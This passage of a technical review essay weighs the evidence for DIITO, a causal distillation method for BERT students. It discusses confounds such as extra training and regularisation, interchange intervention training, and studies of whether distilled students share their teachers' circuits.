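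Wu and colleagues also tested DIITO with only 15% of WikiText. It again lowered perplexity, and FULL did best. The December 2021 version gives the improvement as 2.85%, compared with 13.7% on the full corpus. The benefit was smaller with less text, which is slightly at odds with the released code's description of DIITO as helpful when resources are scarce.

### What caused the gains

The DIITO students had more training than the standard ones. In each pass, the algorithm pairs the corpus with a shuffled copy of itself, so a DIITO student processes every sentence twice, once as the source and once as the base. According to a footnote in the December 2021 version, the standard losses use only one sentence of each pair, so a standard student learns from each sentence three times in three passes, compared with six times for a DIITO student.

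The second sentence also provides fairly ordinary training. A swap leaves 70% of the token positions alone, so matching the teacher's predictions afterwards resembles standard distillation with some disturbance added. A good control would keep the second sentence and the fourth loss but omit the swap. A cruder control would train the standard student for six passes. Wu and colleagues report neither control, nor how long the standard students took to train.

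Causal Distillation for Language Models doesn't test a deliberately wrong alignment. If DIITO works by transferring the teacher's causal structure, pairing layers at random or in reverse order should stop it from working. LATE unintentionally comes close to such a test because it pairs early student layers with late teacher layers. Yet at six layers, its GLUE score is slightly higher than those of MIDDLE and plain FULL.

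Wu and colleagues would say that the richest alignment brought the largest gains, which is true for perplexity. With six-layer students, FULL reached 13.59, compared with 14.93 for LATE, a gap several times the spread between seeds. FULL also had the lowest perplexity with three-layer students. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of alignment matters, but it is ambiguous. FULL swaps states at every layer of the student, so the gain could come from more varied training as well as from a more sensible correspondence with the teacher. The number of aligned layers can't fully explain the results, because with six-layer students MIDDLE, which aligns one layer, had a lower perplexity than LATE, which aligns two, though the two were equal with three-layer students.

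Work on ordinary hidden-state matching gives a reason to be wary of explanations that rely on the right layers. Yu and colleagues trained three-layer BERT students to match their teacher's hidden states under several pairings. On MNLI, students that began with the teacher's weights scored:

| Pairing of layers | MNLI accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No matching of hidden states | 77.4 |
| In order | 79.7 |
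| In reverse order | 79.2 |
| In random order | 79.3 |
| All student layers with the middle teacher layer | 79.4 |

Matching layers improved scores by about two points, and it hardly mattered which layers were matched, though order did matter on SST-2, where matching in order scored 92.3% and in reverse 89.6%. According to Yu and colleagues, the choice matters little because the teacher's layers lie in roughly the same direction from the student's hidden state, so each pulls the student the same way. That explanation doesn't carry over directly to DIITO, which compares outputs after a swap, but the lesson about controls still applies, because a method can benefit from a layer pairing even if the pairing isn't right.

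A possible alternative explanation is regularisation, which is anything in training that keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely and so helps it with new ones. Haidar, Anchuri and colleagues (2021) had already matched students to randomly chosen teacher layers in *RAIL-KD* and described the effect as regularisation.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, tested the idea more drastically by replacing the teacher with one that gives every answer the same probability, and so carries no information about the task. On a set of recorded spoken commands, a network trained without a teacher reached 87.0% accuracy, the best one with a real teacher 88.7%, and the best one with the uniform teacher 89.2%. Networks trained with the uniform teacher often did best on images too. From more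 than 4,000 trained networks, they conclude that distillation works less as a transfer of knowledge than as a data-dependent regulariser.

I doubt this explains everything about BERT students. The language experiments in that study used tiny models trained on Shakespeare, and most of the others were on classifying images and sounds. When Sanh and colleagues removed the teacher's soft targets from DistilBERT's training, its GLUE score fell by 2.96 points. When they instead removed the hidden words as targets, it fell by only 0.31. They didn't try an empty teacher, but the teacher's predictions seem to carry useful information in this setting.

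Regularisation is a more serious alternative explanation for DIITO's additional gain. Starshak's noise experiment supports it, since randomly disturbing both models recovered most of the benefit on SST-2. The alignments also score almost equally on GLUE, which suggests the same explanation. I suspect that extra training and regularisation explain much of the GLUE gain and that the alignment helps somewhat with perplexity, but the experiments cannot separate these causes.

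### Replications and current practice

Nobody appears to have repeated the pretraining experiments at their original scale or a larger one. The code's results table has an empty row for a six-layer DIITO student trained on all 3.3 billion tokens. The box for releasing that model is unticked, and the code was last changed in May 2022.

Starshak's course project is the closest to a replication, though Wu advised on it and it distilled each student for a single task. With a tenth of the training data, DIITO helped on SST-2 and raised the CoLA score from 15.0 to 28.5 and QNLI from 83.3 to 86.7, while MRPC fell from 72.0 to 71.0. With all the SST-2 data, students with and without DIITO both scored 90.94. One would expect the benefit to vanish with plentiful data if DIITO acts as a regulariser, but this comparison covers one task and very few runs.

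Distillation has moved to models that write text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) covers an approach in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. A fixed set of teacher answers doesn't show the student how to continue after a mistake that only the student would make. Developers also combine several specialist teachers, mix distillation with reinforcement learning, or have a model teach itself by showing one copy of it the solution. A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student, because a small student may be unable to learn what the teacher offers.

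Most of these methods still compare outputs, but interest in internal states has returned. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) describes a way to align chosen circuits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with those in a 1-billion-parameter model. *OPMD* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and the closest to DIITO's original idea. It starts from the same objection as Wu and colleagues, that similar hidden states need not function the same way. Shi, Li and colleagues translated a teacher's hidden states into the student's format and inserted them into the student. Training the translation for its effect on the student's answers improved them, whereas training it to produce states close to the student's own could badly disrupt them.

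The method has two stages. First it trains small connecting networks that feed the teacher's states into a frozen student, so that the combination predicts text as the teacher does. Then it trains the student alone to reproduce the combination's hidden states on text the student has written. The method makes no swaps between inputs, so it doesn't test DIITO.

On 40 problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, a student with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 14.5% to 39.1%, compared with 35.3% for distillation on outputs alone. With a teacher specialised in mathematics, the student reached 40.2%, compared with 33.1% for outputs alone. Shi and colleagues also compared the amount of training, including the first stage. Their student reached 39.0% after 768 updates, while the output-only student reached 36.5% after 1,024. On this benchmark, at least, the advantage does not come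 from more training. The 2022 experiments did not check this.

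## Tests of whether students share their teachers' mechanisms

Wu and colleagues report perplexity and task scores for their students, but not the DIITO loss on held-out text or interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which two models give the same answer. Their claim that DIITO pushes a student towards its teacher's causal structure therefore rests on the form of the loss and on benchmark scores, which extra training or regularisation could also explain. The same eight researchers had already measured interchange intervention accuracy in their paper on IIT.

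Researchers could test this with little computation by performing the same swap in student and teacher on held-out sentences and counting how often the models' top words agree. Counting every swap, however, would overstate how well any student shares the teacher's mechanisms. A swap leaves 70% of the token positions alone, so it may often leave the teacher's top word unchanged, and a student that merely imitates the teacher on ordinary text would then agree with it. A fair test would count only the swaps that change the teacher's top word, and would compare the DIITO student with a standard student that started from the same copied weights. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the evidence has to come from related methods and from ordinary distilled models.

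### Networks trained to follow a program

Geiger and colleagues tried IIT on three tasks, each with a program for the network to follow. One task uses four handwritten digits in a grid. A top-left digit of 0 to 3 points to the top right, 4 to 6 to the bottom left, and 7 to 9 to the bottom right. The training set left out some kinds of grid, such as those with a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and the test used those kinds.

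| Training | Correct answers, test | Interchange accuracy, training | Interchange accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Standard plus digit-reading loss | 0.00 | 89.35 | 20.50 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| IIT | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |
| IIT plus digit-reading loss | 96.01 | 99.10 | 96.64 |
| IIT, same-position swaps only | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |

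The digit-reading loss trains the network so that a simple classifier can read each digit from the part of the hidden state assigned to it. Used alone, this loss did not help on the test grids. Encoding each digit in the right place was not enough, which supports the reasoning behind DIITO.

The researchers also tried data augmentation, swapping digits between the images themselves and using the program to label the new grids. This method came within about three points of IIT on both test measures without any access to hidden states, so most of the improvement on this task did not require internal swaps.

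The last row also matters for DIITO because DIITO, as Wu and colleagues define it, always puts a vector back in the position it came from. When IIT's swaps stayed within one position, interchange accuracy was almost perfect on the training grids and collapsed on the test grids. The successful version also moved states between positions, for example by inserting the state for one image's top-left digit where the state for another image's bottom-right digit belongs. Ordinary text has no artificial gap like the one in these grids, so this result doesn't mean that DIITO will fail. But it shows that a network can learn the swaps in its training data without learning a structure that carries over, so a test of DIITO students should use unfamiliar text.

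IIT gave mixed results on a navigation task in which the network reads a command describing a target object and produces a series of moves. On unfamiliar combinations involving size, IIT raised the share of correct sequences from 41.67% to 65.65% and interchange accuracy from 35.57% to 65.18%. On unfamiliar directions, the share of correct sequences was only 0.26% and interchange accuracy only 5.24%.

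The third task is the most relevant because the network is BERT. Given two sentences, such as "every baker happily eats some stale bread" and "some angry baker does not eat some bread", it predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The program first computes how the two verb phrases relate ("happily eats some stale bread" entails "eat some bread") and then uses that relation to compare the full sentences. Geiger and colleagues aligned this intermediate relation with BERT's vector for the first sentence's verb, at one of several layers.

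When the program's step was matched to layer 6 or later, IIT brought both accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%. Data augmentation also produced perfect answers, but interchange accuracy was very low. Two BERT models can therefore have the same score even if only one follows the program at the chosen place, so the GLUE results cannot show whether DIITO transfers mechanisms.

Low interchange accuracy is also ambiguous. The measure tests an algorithm and a location together, so the augmented BERT may compute the same relation somewhere else. Location clearly mattered here, because IIT did worse when the researchers placed the step in BERT's first few layers. The LATE students' first layers have to stand in for BERT's last ones, so these students would probably do badly on a direct test, despite their good GLUE scores.

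### Putting named concepts in chosen places

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, combined imitation with IIT in a way they could check against a model's actual behaviour. They copied a model that rates restaurant reviews and trained the copy to give the same ratings as the original. They also assigned each of four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) to a slice of one hidden vector. In BERT, each slice was 192 of the vector's 768 numbers. When they replaced a review's "service" slice with one from a review that praised the service, they trained the copy to give the rating that the original gave to a version of the first review edited to praise the service.

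On new reviews, the prediction error, measured as the distance between the predicted and actual changes in BERT's output, was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier explanation method. The copy rated reviews almost as well as the original, with an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.70. A version that described the change in an extra input token, without swaps, also had an error of 0.45, so the accuracy of the predictions did not depend on the swaps. The swaps helped by putting each concept in a known place.

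This is better evidence of what a swap means than any for DIITO. But the copy is as large as the original, people had labelled the concepts, and the original processed only real text. In DIITO, the teacher's targets come from swapped states, and nobody has said what those states represent.

### Work done by unaligned parts

IIT swaps only the parts of a network that correspond to something in the program. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the other parts may still influence the answer. Their example is a three-node network that should compute $3x + 2$, where only one node corresponds to the program's intermediate step.

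Suppose the aligned node computes $3x$, the other two compute $x + 1$ and $1 - x$, and the network adds all three. For $x = 4$ it gets 12 + 5 − 3 = 14, which is correct. If we replace the aligned node's value with the one for $x = 10$, the total is 30 + 5 − 3 = 32, which matches the program's output after the same swap. The network will pass every such test. But the $x + 1$ node should have no effect on the answer, and replacing its value with the one for $x = 10$ changes the total from 14 to 12 + 11 − 3 = 20.

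Strict IIT adds a loss that penalises the network if swapping an unaligned node makes the answer incorrect for the base input. Gupta and colleagues trained small transformers on 16 simple programs with and without this loss. Both kinds reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on validation data. Without the strict loss, swapping unaligned nodes often changed the answer. With it, the typical unaligned node had no effect in any of the 16 models, and the largest effect was a changed answer in 9% of cases. In 11 of these models, swapping any node in the program's circuit changed the answer every time.

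Even strict training keeps unaligned nodes from affecting the output mainly under the type of intervention used in training. Gupta and colleagues found that setting a typical unaligned node to zero, instead of swapping its value, changed 75% of one model's answers. They note that researchers widely regard zeroing as unreliable, but also that the circuits may not be entirely correct.

This problem may be less serious for DIITO, because under the FULL alignment, training can swap any part of the student. Each step picks one student layer and 30% of the positions, so it swaps any given vector about 5% of the time in a six-layer student and about 10% of the time in a three-layer student. DIITO also has some of the effect of the strict loss, because it trains the student to ignore a swap when the corresponding swap makes no difference to the teacher's predictions.

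The 70% of positions that stay in place still weaken the test. If both models keep a spare copy of some information at one of them, they may agree after the swap whatever the swapped vectors contained. The effects of neighbouring positions can also cancel out. In the $3x + 2$ network, swapping both unaligned nodes gives 12 + 11 − 9 = 14, as if neither did anything. The standard version of DIITO swaps a run of neighbouring tokens, so it would often miss contributions that cancel. The variant that swaps scattered tokens should more often swap one neighbour without the other, but Wu and colleagues compared the two versions only on benchmarks.

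MIDDLE and LATE have a larger gap because they never swap most of a six-layer student's layers. The later layers receive all their information through the middle layer, but that information can pass through at positions that aren't swapped.

### What ordinary distillation keeps

DIITO would have little to fix if ordinary students already used their teachers' mechanisms. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the circuits of several teachers and students. They focused mainly on GPT-2, a 12-layer model that predicts the next word, and its six-layer student DistilGPT-2. The task was to continue a series of numbers scattered through a text ("Van done in 1. Hat done in 2 …"). They disabled components one at a time and measured the drop in the model's preference for the correct next number over the last number in the series. This preference is the difference between the two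 numbers' raw scores, which was 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2.

Three attention heads, which move information between tokens, had clear counterparts in the student. The table gives the percentage fall in score after disabling each head. The falls in points, in brackets, are calculated from these percentages and the two starting scores.

| What the head does | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
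| Detects the numbers | layer 4, head 4: 33% (2.0) | layer 2, head 4: 88% (3.3) |
| Moves them to the last token | layer 7, head 11: 42% (2.5) | layer 3, head 11: 73% (2.7) |
| Finds the next number | layer 9, head 1: 35% (2.1) | layer 4, head 1: 78% (2.9) |

The student had no counterpart to a fourth GPT-2 attention head, which responds to repeated items. One of the student's MLPs (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) seemed to combine the work of two MLPs in GPT-2. The student also lacked an MLP that pushed GPT-2 slightly towards the wrong answer.

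Haskins and Adams conclude that students rely more heavily on fewer components, which makes them more fragile. The percentages exaggerate the difference between student and teacher because the student starts from a lower score. Measured in points, the attention head that moves the numbers matters almost equally in both models.

DistilBERT, the ordinary student closest to those in the 2022 experiments, had also lost the head for repeated items. Disabling its number-detecting head removed its entire preference for the right answer, while disabling BERT's counterpart removed only 7%. The last layer's MLP is the clearest example of what Wu and colleagues suspected, that similar internal states can play different causal roles. Its activations in the two models were very similar (a cosine similarity of 0.93), but disabling it reduced BERT's preference by 77% and DistilBERT's by only 5%. Both models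 were poor at the task, however, with preferences of only 1.17 and 0.49, so these percentages are not very reliable.

Haskins and Adams also devised an alignment score that combines how similar the matched components are with how equally the two models depend on them. On the number task, BERT and DistilBERT scored 0.89, and GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.95. But GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.77, so a score near 0.9 is weaker evidence of shared mechanisms than it seems.

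Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, tested DistilGPT-2 on two other tasks and got opposite results. One task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to". GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 only 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-2 has heads that copy the correct name, but no head in DistilGPT-2 performed this function. The other task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later. DistilGPT-2 was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2. The attention pattern of GPT-2's main comparison head (layer 9, head 1) reappeared almost exactly in a DistilGPT-2 head (layer 4, head 1), with a correlation of 0.945.

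Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student actively remapping the teacher's mechanism into an earlier layer, but a simpler explanation is that the student inherited the heads. DistilGPT-2 began with copies of alternate GPT-2 layers, and all three pairs in the table above have the same head number in teacher and student, which would be very unlikely by chance with 12 heads per layer. DistilBERT's number-detecting head doesn't fit this pattern. DIITO students also begin with copied layers, so finding one of BERT's mechanisms in them would not show that DIITO had put it there.

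The student that failed on names did not match its teacher's answers, so its failure also doesn't show that a student can match them by other means. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that distillation itself brings students closer to their teachers. It compares interactions, which are combinations of inputs that jointly affect a model's output. Distilled students shared more of their teachers' important interactions than undistilled students did, though they picked up simple interactions more readily than complex ones.

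### Aligning a known circuit

*Circuit Distillation*, by Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, provides the strongest direct evidence that training can transfer a mechanism. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the teacher and versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters as students. One task was to remember which object is in which box. The other was to work out what a character in a story believes, such as where Sarah thinks her book is after Tom has moved it.

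Wadhwa and colleagues adapted a method from earlier research on Llama models to find the teacher heads that matter for tracking the boxes, and used a similar method for beliefs. They then disabled heads one at a time and paired teacher and student heads whose removal left the two models with similar accuracy. They trained only the student's circuit heads, with one loss for the teacher's answers and another for the similarity of each pair. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, is high when two heads represent the same inputs as similar to each other, and it works for heads of different sizes.

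| Training | Boxes, 1B | Boxes, 3B | Beliefs, 1B | Beliefs, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Same, plus randomly paired heads | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Same, plus whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Same, plus matched heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

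The teacher scored 0.85 on boxes and 0.76 on beliefs. Random pairing left the students worse than before training, which rules out the idea that any extra matching would have helped. The 2022 experiments lack this kind of control.

Wadhwa and colleagues then compared matched heads in the 1-billion-parameter student and its teacher, using box prompts the student had not seen in training. The heads' similarity had risen from 0.37 to 0.71, versus 0.41 after training on answers alone. Since the loss directly rewards this similarity, the rise mainly shows that the training worked as intended on new prompts.

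A test of causal importance is more informative, because the training did not optimise it directly. The researchers replaced each head's contribution with one from a different prompt, measured the damage to the right answer, and compared how the heads ranked in the student and the teacher. The rank correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.27 after training on answers alone, and to 0.55 after training with matched heads. With only 34 pairs of heads, the difference between 0.27 and 0.55 is suggestive but not firm. Training with matched heads also led the student's heads to direct more attention to the correct object, 0.56 compared with 0.44 after training on answers alone. Together, these results make it unlikely that regularisation explains the whole gain.

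Wadhwa and colleagues' method requires knowing the teacher's circuit and having a student that can already do the task a little. DIITO requires only a rough correspondence between layers, so it can work on general pretraining, which Wadhwa and colleagues explicitly exclude from their aims. However, DIITO doesn't identify any particular mechanism whose transfer one could check.

Wadhwa and colleagues say their paper is, to their knowledge, "the first work to frame distillation as targeted mechanistic transfer". The claim is defensible because of the word "targeted", but DIITO had pursued the broader goal of transferring causal structure years earlier, and they do not cite it. Their whole-layer baseline matches the attention outputs of student and teacher layers on ordinary inputs, without DIITO's activation swaps, so its small gains over training on answers alone do not show how DIITO would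 have performed.
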